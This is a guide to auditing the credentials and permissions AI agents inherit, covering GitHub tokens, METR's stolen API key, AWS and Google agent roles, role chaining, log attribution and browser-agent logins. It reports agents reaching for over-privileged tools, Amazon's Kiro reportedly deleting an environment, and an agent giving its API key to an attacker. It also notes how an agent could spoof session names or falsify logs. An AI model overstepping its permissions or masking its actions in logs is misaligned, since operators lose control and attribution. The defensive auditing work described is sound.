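The most direct way is to edit a workflow file. A classic token normally needs the `workflow` scope for this. Without it, the token can still add a workflow file to a branch if a file with the same path and contents already exists on another branch of the repository. Fine-grained tokens have a separate workflow permission. GitHub's ready-made form for a token to "update code and open a pull request" includes that permission, with a note to remove it if it isn't needed.

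Instead of editing the workflow file, an agent can edit a script that the workflow runs, which requires only write access to code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) found that 30.9% of the public repositories it studied had at least one workflow that ran a script from the repository itself. At the time, GitHub by default gave secrets to workflows started by a pull request within the same repository, so an agent with write access could propose a changed script, and the script could run with the secrets before anyone approved the change. The researchers also found that every step of a job could read all the secrets the workflow used, including secrets that had not been passed to that step. GitHub replied that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict it.

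Starting an existing workflow requires even less access. The MCP server's tool for this is outside its default set and needs only the `repo` scope. An agent can use it to deploy software if the workflow does that.

For each repository where the agent can write, the auditor should list the workflows, what triggers them and the names of the secrets they use. The "Can change" field then includes whatever those secrets give access to, such as the company's account at a package registry.

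### Where the 99.8% figure comes from

The workflow's own token is another inherited identity. Parkinson and colleagues, citing a study by Koishybayev and colleagues, write that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged.

The researchers searched a public archive of GitHub events from 2019 to July 2021 for activity by the account that workflows act under. After removing copies and repositories without workflows, they had 213,854 repositories with 447,238 workflow files. They checked each file for a `permissions` field, which sets what the workflow's token may do. Only 900 files, or 0.2%, had one. The rest received GitHub's default permissions, which then included write access to the repository's code, and the researchers counted them as over-privileged.

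The figure therefore measures how rarely developers changed a permissive default. The researchers did not compare each workflow's permissions with the ones it used, and some workflows need write access. Their sample probably overrepresents these workflows, because they found repositories through changes and comments made by workflows. They also read files but not repository settings, where an owner can also restrict the default.

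In 2023 GitHub made read-only token access the default for new organisations and new personal repositories, but existing ones kept their settings. If a workflow in an older repository has no `permissions` field, the auditor should look up the default in the repository's settings. The log of a recent job also shows the permissions its token received.

### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

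Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably used the narrowest tool that worked. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with eleven models and 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools could complete each task. Three had ordinary privileges, while the other three had broader access or bypassed a safeguard. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. At first, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions.

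Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS deletion also followed a failed login.

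Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this result to support a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each loan uses up a budget that refills slowly, and the model sees the price before it chooses. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination: text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send data out. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. An agent that already reads public issues would pay 1.5 units a minute to read a public project's code. To write there as well, it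 would pay 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, because writing in public is a way to send data out.

The paper contains no experiments, only a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. In it, an agent fixing a build read the code first, then requested write access for six minutes, using 93 units of its budget. Requesting read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. A second agent, following planted instructions, obtained eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the system refused the pull request that would have published their contents. The system's guarantees hold only if every credential passes through it. A forgotten token on the agent's machine would bypass it, so the proposal depends on an audit like this one.

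The paper leaves open whether models would respond to visible prices. Later in October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler version without budgets or enforcement. They reused the 544 tasks with eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For comparison, they tried a written instruction to prefer the least privilege, and an unrelated label giving the tool's response time. The largest drop from labels alone was in Qwen3.5-397B:

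| Added information | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate of early use but barely changed how often the model avoided powerful tools altogether. The model typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction helped more because it told the model to retry.

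Other models reacted differently. Labels alone raised the share of tasks that Kimi K2.5 finished with ordinary tools from 5.5% to 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but it often stopped after the errors and reported failure, so without added information it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B more often called nonexistent tools, and its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. Models newer than these eight are now in use and may behave better.

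Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, not as a replacement. Even with both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of the tasks. If its credentials had lacked the permissions those calls required, the service would have refused them all.

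## METR: an API key left on an experimental server

An auditor would expect to find GitHub tokens on developers' laptops and build machines, but keys also end up on machines that the organisation does not manage. In March 2026, a thief took an API key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, from a researcher's personal cloud server. The thief spent three weeks using AI models on METR's credits, which METR had received for free. METR (2026) published an account of the theft on 31 August.

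### The theft

The researcher was running agents on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The web app that controlled them was on the public internet and was supposed to require a Google login. An AI model had written most of the app's code from plain-language requests ("vibe coding"). The login check failed open, meaning that when it stopped working, the app let everyone in. This can happen if, for example, a program skips the check whenever a setting is missing. The app gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

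METR suspects that the attacker looked through lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent provided it. The register's "Path" field for such a key should therefore include everyone who can message the agent.

The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to get back in later. If METR had merely replaced the stolen API key and put the new one on the same server, the attacker could have taken that too.

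The stolen key belonged to METR's account for publicly available models. The thief's use would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices, or nearly $29,000 a day, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR says nobody noticed because its staff were used to large volumes of requests and odd error messages about rate limits, especially when testing unreleased models. Its internal dashboard also did not show every user the requests that had hit those limits. Because METR wasn't paying, no budget ran out, and it had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

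A bill can reveal that an API key was stolen, but not necessarily in time to prevent a large loss. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month. In February, someone used their key to run up roughly $82,000 in two days.

### Why the thief got no further

METR sorts its data and keys into four categories:

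| Category | Data | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts already public | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models; hidden reasoning | Keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None |

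The researcher had no access to the last two categories, so could not have left a key for either on the server. This protection depended on what METR had issued to the researcher, so it worked even though METR did not control the server. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one API key.

In a second incident, in May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold nothing more sensitive than the second category, but it also contained some output from the third. An outside researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had also probed the same address, but METR believes they did not find the flaw. An auditor filling in the "Can read" field should therefore check what a database contains as well as how its owner has labelled it.

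METR was generally careful about security. In February, a month before the theft, METR (2026) had described its controls: only approved programs could run on its computers, most services accepted logins only from approved devices, and an automated system monitored the logs of most platforms. These controls applied to METR's own equipment and accounts. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), in which an outside auditor assessed the design of its controls as of August 2025, was also limited in scope. It covered the platform on which METR runs its evaluations and excluded "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts". That exclusion is reasonable for an audit of one platform, but an identity audit needs to cover experiments too, because that is where people are most likely to leave a key behind.

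After METR traced the traffic to the server, it revoked all the researcher's access, shut the server down, copied its disk for investigation and replaced every credential stored on the server. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the model's developer. METR then tightened its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines and began requiring a security review before a researcher puts an app on the public internet. It added spending alerts to keys where it could and reduced false alarms. By the end of July it had hired a head of security, shut down old systems, shortened the life of its credentials and begun to monitor keys for unusual use.

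### Finding abandoned experiments

A search of METR's own machines would have missed the researcher's server. To find experiments like this, an auditor has to start from records that people create as a side effect of running them.

| What to look for | Why it is easy to miss | Records that may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal cloud accounts | The organisation doesn't own them | Expense claims; network addresses in a key's usage log |
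| Demonstrations | Someone built them for one meeting and left them online | Domain registrations; certificate records |
| Notebooks, which combine code with its output | A key can remain in the saved output after someone removes it from the code | Shared drives and repositories; provider key lists |
| Trial projects | The trial ended, but nobody closed the project | Cloud bills broken down by project; provider key lists |
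| Idle agents | They still run on a schedule, though nobody reads the results | Small, regular charges; dates of last use |
| Keys with no spending limit | They look like any other key | The provider's limit settings and usage reports |

Billing records are a good place to start, but an auditor who looks only at the largest charges could miss an idle agent, which may cost a few dollars a month. Its charges stand out mainly because they never vary, even at weekends. Usage covered by free credits may not appear on a bill, so for an account like METR's the auditor also needs usage reports.

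*Provider key lists* show keys regardless of where copies are stored. Anthropic, for instance, lets administrators list every API key with its workspace and status (active, inactive, expired or archived) and filter the list by who created each key. The list does not show where the copies are, so an auditor at METR would still have had to ask everyone who used the key where they had put it. This is much harder when several people share a key.

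*Domain and certificate records* reveal websites. A site needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and certificate issuers publish new certificates in public logs. METR thinks its attacker may have used these logs, and a defender can search them for the organisation's name and domains. The search will miss a demonstration site under an employee's own domain. It can also miss a site whose certificate covers all addresses under a domain, because the log does not list those addresses individually.

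Expense claims can fill some of these gaps, because employees often claim reimbursement for renting a server or subscribing to a trial. Someone who pays out of pocket and claims nothing leaves no such record, so the auditor has to ask people directly. The auditor will probably get better answers by promising not to punish anyone who admits to an old demonstration.

The questions should also cover keys staff entered into other companies' experimental products. *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a new social media service left a database containing large numbers of API keys open to the public. A customer who had stopped using such a service could still have a working key in its database.

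### The order of removal

Once the auditor has found a leftover credential, the safest order for removing it is:

1. Find the owner. AWS, for example, lets administrators look up which user has a given key. If that person has left, the team that pays for the account can decide.
2. Check when someone last used the credential, and for what. This is easier if each application has its own key, as AWS's *Secure access keys* recommends, because the logs then show which application made a request.
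3. If a program still needs access, issue a narrower replacement, preferably a short-lived one. Move the program to it and confirm that it works.
4. Disable the old credential.
5. Watch for failures over a full business cycle.
6. Delete the credential.
7. End any sessions that programs or people started with it.
8. Test that the service refuses it, then delete the remaining copies.

Disabling comes before deletion because an administrator can reactivate a disabled AWS key. Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys* gives the same advice. Its keys never expire by default, and nobody can restore them after deletion. Google recommends waiting until the customer is sure that nothing needs the key, but doesn't say how long that takes. A month is enough for a program that runs every night or prepares the payroll, but a quarterly report needs three months. Waiting adds little security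 risk, since a thief can't use a disabled key unless someone reactivates it. The auditor should restrict who can do that.

On services that only allow deleting a key, the auditor may be able to get a similar effect by first removing permissions from the account behind it.

Ending sessions is a separate step because a long-lived key can often produce temporary credentials, which keep working after the key is deleted. Google Cloud warns that deleting a service account key does not revoke temporary credentials issued from it. On AWS, these credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. They will have expired after a month of waiting, so on AWS this step matters mostly when someone has to remove a key quickly. Other services may have longer sessions. The auditor should also look for keys and users created with the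 old credential.

The final test takes time because a deleted key can keep working for several minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials in which the security company Aikido deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys worked for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google's service account keys stopped working after about 5 seconds, and its newer keys for Gemini models after about a minute. The delay occurs because the deletion does not reach all of Google's servers at once. In one trial, only 5% of requests succeeded a minute after deletion, so a single request at that point would very likely have been refused even though the key still worked. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes. The auditor should repeat a harmless request during that time and check that any refusal is due to the key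 itself.

### When someone may have stolen the credential

If a credential shows signs of theft, such as unexplained use or exposure, the auditor should disable it before looking for its owner. METR's key had been on a server open to the internet, which was reason enough to disable it before anyone knew of the $600,000. AWS's *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?* tells customers to deactivate a suspect key immediately, then search the logs for how it was used and check the account for unfamiliar users, servers and charges.

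The UK's Ministry of Justice goes further. It tells staff to delete the whole user when an AWS key leaks, before they notify the team that owned it, create new credentials and read the logs. Deletion is harder to undo, but it also stops the temporary credentials obtained through the user. Rotating the user's key does not, as Kruse explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, an older post that AWS still publishes. Customers who want to keep the user can add a rule that rejects every temporary credential issued before a chosen time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the equivalent step for a shared role interrupts every program that uses it.

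Kruse allows one exception to disabling an exposed key first. If the key can only read data that its owner meant to publish, the owner can create the replacement and move programs to it before disabling the old key. Applying this exception requires knowing what the key can do, and an auditor often doesn't know that yet about a leftover key.

### The fear of breaking something

Many administrators leave old keys alone because a forgotten program may depend on one. A survey published in March 2026 by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that this is common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that the respondents, over 500 security professionals, fear breaking service accounts by changing their credentials. According to SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026),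 85% of respondents were based in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The survey's best-known figure is that 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of their machine credentials every 90 days. This appears to count everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three quarters of them. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, reports that 59% rotate fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 15% don't know their rate. If these groups do not overlap, the remaining 18% rotate between half and three quarters, which most people would count as "most". The 59% is therefore the safer figure, and it still describes a widespread problem. Security vendors sponsored the research, but Greene states that they had no part in its design or analysis. Sophos (2026), itself a security vendor, asked a different question and found that 34% of organisations regularly audit or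 rotate such credentials.

The 90-day target is common, and both AWS and Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* recommend it. It would have been a weak defence for METR, because if a key is stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the chance that the next rotation falls within three weeks is 21/90, or about 23%. Rotation is more useful for finding forgotten copies, because every program still using the old key fails once that key is disabled. It does not reduce a key's permissions, and replacing a key that nobody needs would only create another unneeded key.

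People are right to fear outages. Kruse warns that disabling a key affects any application still using it, and so recommends disabling a key before deleting it. If a payroll program stops, an administrator can reactivate the key within minutes, and the auditor has learned of a use that nobody had recorded. The auditor can then give the program its own narrower credential and disable the old key again. It helps to disable keys on a working day when the people who run the important systems are available, and to avoid the end of a quarter.

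Practice also makes the procedure less risky. An AWS post introducing Ilac's rotation steps argues that an organisation that changes keys regularly has already tested each step. An organisation that has never changed its keys could start with one with no recorded use for a year, and later change the key its payment system uses.

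## Amazon: cloud roles borrowed from engineers or created by default

The API key stolen from METR was a string that somebody had copied to a server. Agents that run in a cloud often use a role instead, which has no permanent key. On AWS, a person or program *assumes* a role and receives temporary credentials, and the role's policies determine what those credentials can do. Some agents have a role that an engineer was already using, and others have one that a set-up tool created for them. Events at Amazon in late 2025 illustrate both.

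### The Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. The report, summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption mainly affected China.

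Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. They also described a second outage involving an AI tool. In both cases, the engineers made their changes without the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires.

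Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or a person working manually could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts.

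Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in an internal system or in another part of Amazon.

Amazon and the employees agree that an engineer was using Kiro in December, that the engineer's role allowed a damaging change, and that a service went down. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is consistent with the employees' account that approval was missing. They disagree about whether the agent's decision matters. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Amazon also hasn't said whether the engineer approved the change.

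If the employees are right, an auditor should treat every role an engineer uses as a role the engineer's agent can use. A rule that engineers ask a colleague first may not restrain the agent, so the service has to enforce it. If Amazon is right, people misjudged what the role could do, and the auditor should work out its permissions from the policies instead of asking its users. An audit needs both steps, whichever account is correct. Kiro's request for authorization is a setting in the tool and does not reduce the role's permissions.

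Amazon gave a similar explanation in March, after outages in its retail business. It said only one of them involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. Fortune (2026) notes that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

### Default roles in AgentCore and Vertex AI

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service that hosts agents. Its starter toolkit can set up a new agent automatically, including a memory store for past conversations, a repository for the container image (the agent's packaged program) and an execution role for the agent to act under. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that the toolkit created. Several of their permissions covered every resource of a given type in the customer's AWS account:

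| Resource | What the default role allowed |
|---|---|
| Memory stores | Reading and changing any agent's stored conversations |
| Container images | Downloading any image, including those of unrelated programs |
| Code interpreters | Running code in any of them |
| Agents | Starting any other agent |

One agent could read another's memory because the policy ended in a wildcard, `memory/*`, instead of naming the agent's own store. The agent still needed the other store's identifier, but Unit 42 found one inside a container image the same role could download. An auditor should therefore not treat a hard-to-guess identifier as a limit on access.

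The code interpreter is a separate environment in which an agent runs code it has written. The interpreter has its own role, and AWS applies that role's permissions to whatever the code does. Suppose an agent's role can't read payroll files, but the finance team's interpreter can. If the agent is allowed to use every interpreter in the account, it can read the payroll files. An auditor who looked only at the agent's own role would miss this access.

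After Unit 42 reported its findings in November 2025, AWS replied that the toolkit's roles have "a flat permission structure" and that nobody should use them in production, and it added a warning to its documentation. AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. As of December 2026, the sample execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* has no access to memory stores, code interpreters or other agents, though it can still download every container image in the same account and region. The CLI creates roles to suit each project, but in *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* AWS warns against using the policies the CLI generates in production.

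Existing roles stay the same when AWS updates its documentation. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the starter toolkit gave its execution roles names beginning with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-`, so an auditor can search an account for any that remain.

Google had a similar default. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes agents on Google's Vertex AI platform that acted through a *service agent*, a service account that Google creates and manages. This account could read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. Its tokens also carried scopes for Gmail and Google Drive, but it would have needed further permissions to open anyone's mail or files. Google revised its documentation and suggested that customers use their own service accounts. When the security company XM Cyber reported related weaknesses, Google replied that the services were "working as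 intended".

Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* now recommends a separate identity for each agent, which limits the agent to its own sessions and memories, but the default is still the shared service agent. Auditors can easily overlook this service agent because the project's permissions page shows it only after they tick "Include Google-provided role grants". For each deployed agent, the `effectiveIdentity` field contains the name of the account it uses.

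### Working out effective permissions

An invented agent can show how an auditor gets from policies to effective permissions. It writes sales reports on AWS under a role called `report-agent`, and one of the role's policies contains this statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::reports/*"
}
```

The three actions are reading, writing and deleting files. The last line limits them to the bucket `reports`. If that line contained only `*`, the statement would cover every bucket, which was the flaw in the AgentCore roles.

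Other policies can add to this statement or restrict it:

| Policy | What it applies to | What it can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | The role | Grant or deny | Grants reading, writing and deleting in `reports`, and reading in `salaries` |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Grant or deny | `invoices` lets the role read; `salaries` denies access to all agents |
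| Permissions boundary | The role | Only limit | Reading and writing in any bucket |
| Session policy | One session of the role | Only limit | Reading in any bucket |

Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* stresses that a boundary never grants anything. A role whose boundary permits writing still needs another policy that grants it. For a role and a resource in the same account, the effective permissions are

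E = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) − D

where I is what the identity policies grant, R is what resource policies grant to the role, B is the boundary, S is the session policy and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. If there is no boundary or session policy, that term drops out. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* confirms that an explicit denial overrides any grant. Large organisations often set further limits for all their accounts, and the auditor applies those as well.

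For `report-agent`, the results are:

| Request | Granted by | Within the boundary? | Within the session policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `reports` | Identity policy | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write to `reports` | Identity policy | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete from `reports` | Identity policy | No | No | Refused |
| Read `invoices` | Bucket's policy | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read `salaries` | Identity policy | Yes | Yes | Refused, as the bucket's policy denies it |

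An auditor who read only the role's own policies would miss the access to `invoices` and wrongly list `salaries`. The block on writing applies only to this session. Whoever starts a session chooses its session policy, so a later session may be able to write. The register should therefore list writing under "Can change" unless the program that starts the agent always applies the same restriction.

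The formula has exceptions. AWS warns that a resource policy can sometimes grant access that the boundary and session policy leave out, depending on the type of identity it names. For instance, a bucket's policy can do this when it names a particular session instead of the role. Encryption keys are stricter than buckets because a key's own policy must explicitly allow access. When the role and the resource belong to different accounts, both accounts must allow the request.

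### Following chains of roles

A role's own permissions may be only the start of what an agent can do, because one role can lead to another. The auditor looks for four kinds of connection:

- The role can *assume* another role, if that role's trust policy (the list of who may assume it) allows this.
- It can *pass* a role to a service, for example by creating a code interpreter that runs under it.
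- It can *invoke* something that already runs under another role, such as an existing interpreter.
- It can *edit* another role's policies, and so give itself access.

The auditor lists every role that the agent's role leads to, then examines each of those in the same way, and stops when a round finds no new ones. The search always ends, because an account has a limited number of roles. For `report-agent`, it takes three rounds:

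| Round | Role examined | New role found | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `report-agent` | `analysis` | Can run code in an interpreter that uses it |
| 2 | `analysis` | `archive` | Can assume it |
| 3 | `archive` | None | |

The `archive` role moves old reports to cheaper storage, so it can delete files from `reports`. The boundary on `report-agent` forbids deletion but doesn't apply to `archive`. The agent can therefore delete reports, and the register should list this ability together with the path. The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own interpreter with a narrower role.

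AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends that an execution role have no more privileges than the people or programs that can invoke it. The auditor can check this at every step of a chain. Here, `analysis` fails the check because it can reach a role that deletes reports, but its caller isn't allowed to delete them.

Role chains that start on a developer's machine can give an agent more access. The AgentCore CLI deploys agents through the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), an AWS tool that creates cloud resources from code. A developer who deploys this way can assume a deployment role, which passes another role to the service that creates the resources. By default, that second role has full administrator access. A coding agent that uses the developer's login can follow the same chain, even if the developer's own policy appears to grant little access. AWS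 advises customers to write narrower policies for these roles in production.

A search of existing roles can miss dangerous roles that a developer is allowed to create. For the older starter toolkit, AWS's documentation gives developers a policy that lets them create and edit any role with `BedrockAgentCore` in its name, and pass roles whose names begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCore`. The policy restricts the names of these roles but not their permissions, so the developer, or an agent using the developer's login, could create a role with almost any permission. The register should therefore record "yes" under "Can grant". An administrator can reduce the risk by requiring a permissions boundary on every new role, since the boundary still applies after somebody edits the role's policies.

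### Why unused access may still be necessary

After establishing what a role can do, the auditor checks what it has done. AWS's *last-accessed data* show when a role last tried to use each service and, for many services, particular actions. These data include refused attempts, so a recent date does not prove that the role has access. IAM Access Analyzer also produces *unused-access findings*, which flag roles, keys and permissions that have not been used within a chosen period, 90 days by default. It can also draft a narrower policy from a role's logged activity, which AWS suggests as a starting point for agents.

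These findings are useful for choosing what to investigate first, but they don't prove that a permission is unneeded. A permission used on one day a year will look unused in about three out of four 90-day periods. Emergency permissions, such as permission to restore a database from a backup, may go unused for years.

A permission can also look unused because nobody recorded its use. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs requests, does not record *data events* unless the customer turns them on. Reading a file in a bucket is a data event, and so is running code in an AgentCore interpreter, as Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains. Without these logs, an auditor might conclude that `report-agent` never uses its interpreter and remove a permission it needs every week. Last-accessed data do not show whether a role has been passed, so the auditor has to investigate that permission separately.

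The fact that an agent used a permission also doesn't prove that it needed it. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents often chose a powerful tool when an ordinary one would have worked. A policy drafted from such an agent's logs would keep the unnecessary permissions. If Kiro did delete an environment in December, a policy based on that month's activity would include permission to delete environments.

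The auditor should ask the role's owner which task requires each unused permission. If nobody can name one, the auditor removes the permission and saves the old policy so an administrator can restore it quickly. Emergency permissions can move to a separate role that a person assumes when necessary, so the agent does not hold them every day.

### Telling the agent from the engineer in the logs

The logs are less useful if an agent and an engineer appear in them under the same name. For an assumed role, a CloudTrail record contains the role's name and a session name, as the sample event in AWS's *CloudTrail* shows. If an engineer called Ortiz runs a coding agent in her own session, the two fields are the same for her requests and the agent's. The table shows what a record would contain if the agent deleted a database under different arrangements:

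| Arrangement | Role and session name in the record | Source identity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the engineer's session | `engineer/ortiz` | None |
| Same role, separate session | `engineer/agent-task-381` | None |
| Separate role | `coding-agent/task-381` | None |
| Separate role with source identity | `coding-agent/task-381` | `ortiz` |

A separate session name is the easiest change, but whoever starts the session chooses the name, so an agent that can start sessions could pick `ortiz` unless the role's trust policy requires names of a certain form. A separate role is more reliable if the agent can't also use the engineer's role. It also lets an administrator cut off the agent without locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage.

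*Source identity* is a value that AWS fixes for the whole session and adds to the session's log records. It stays the same when one role assumes another. In the last row of the table, it identifies Ortiz as the person who started the agent. The program that launches the agent should set the value from her login, because a value chosen by the agent would prove little. Source identity does not cover every chain, because a code interpreter runs in its own session and its records will generally lack the value.

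AWS also marks some requests from agents. According to a post on the AWS Security Blog, AWS's own MCP servers add two labels to every request they make to other AWS services. An administrator can look for the labels in the logs, or write a policy that blocks deletion requests that carry them. An unlabelled request may still come from an agent, because MCP servers that customers run themselves do not add the labels automatically, and a coding agent with a terminal can call AWS without any MCP server.

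When an agent is hosted on AgentCore, CloudTrail records who called it, and CloudWatch stores the commands that people or programs ran in its environment. The auditor can match the two records by request ID. CloudTrail is the stronger evidence because the sample execution role lets an agent write to the CloudWatch logs of every AgentCore agent in its region, so a hijacked agent could add false entries.

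On Google's platform, an agent with its own identity appears in the logs under that identity. If it acts on a user's behalf, the logs show the user too, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Agents that share the default service agent all appear under its name, so an auditor who finds an unexplained deletion under that name has to check every agent in the project.

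## ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome: logged-in browser sessions

On AWS, a company can give an agent its own role, and the logs then show which requests the agent made. An agent in a web browser often uses its owner's logins instead, and most websites cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 and retired it in August 2026. Agents can still work in a person's logged-in browser through OpenAI's newer products or Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

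### How an agent inherits a login

A session cookie holds a long random value that the server issues at login. The browser sends the cookie with every later request to that site, and the server uses the value to find the session and responds as it would to the user.

An agent that operates the browser doesn't need to read the cookie, because the browser attaches it when the agent clicks a button, just as it does when the user clicks. With an extension, the agent's clicks also come from the user's device and network address. A site that doesn't block the agent treats it as the user. Some sites look for other signs of automation, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that they may block its agent.

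Once a login succeeds, the agent can use the account even if the model never saw the password. OpenAI's cloud browser has a sign-in form whose contents the model cannot see. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a similar arrangement in which the password manager 1Password fills in passwords and one-time codes. Both methods keep passwords out of conversations and logs.

### The products in late 2026

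Atlas had two modes. In logged-in mode, the agent could use any site where the user was already signed in. In logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and needed the user's specific approval to log in anywhere. On financial sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

OpenAI has since divided these functions between its desktop app and a Chrome extension, as Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reports. It also offers a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. Whether an agent starts with the user's logins now depends mainly on the product:

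| Product | Sessions the agent can use | Default for a new website |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Chrome extension | Those in the user's Chrome profile | Asks the user |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT app | Its own | Asks the user |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Its own, on a remote computer | Asks the user |
| Claude in Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile | Screens each action itself; asks on some sites |

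OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension only for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile. The other two browsers start without the user's logins but can gain them later. If a user signs in to an accounting site in the cloud browser, the session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. ChatGPT decides when to use the cloud browser, so the auditor should list these sessions even if the user remembers only one task.

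Site permissions are broad. OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension lets a user allow a site for one chat, allow it permanently, or turn off permission prompts for all sites, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk. None of these choices separates reading from writing. If a user allows a webmail site so that the agent can find one message, the same permission covers sending and deleting mail, although a confirmation prompt may still stop a particular action.

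Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three approval modes. In the manual mode, the user approves each action. In the automatic mode, the default in the current side panel, Claude checks its own actions and asks the user when it needs to. In the third mode, Claude skips approvals and nothing checks its actions automatically. Yet the guide lists permanent deletions and new authorizations among the actions that need explicit permission in every mode. An auditor who finds a browser set to skip approvals should test those exceptions on a disposable account before relying on them.

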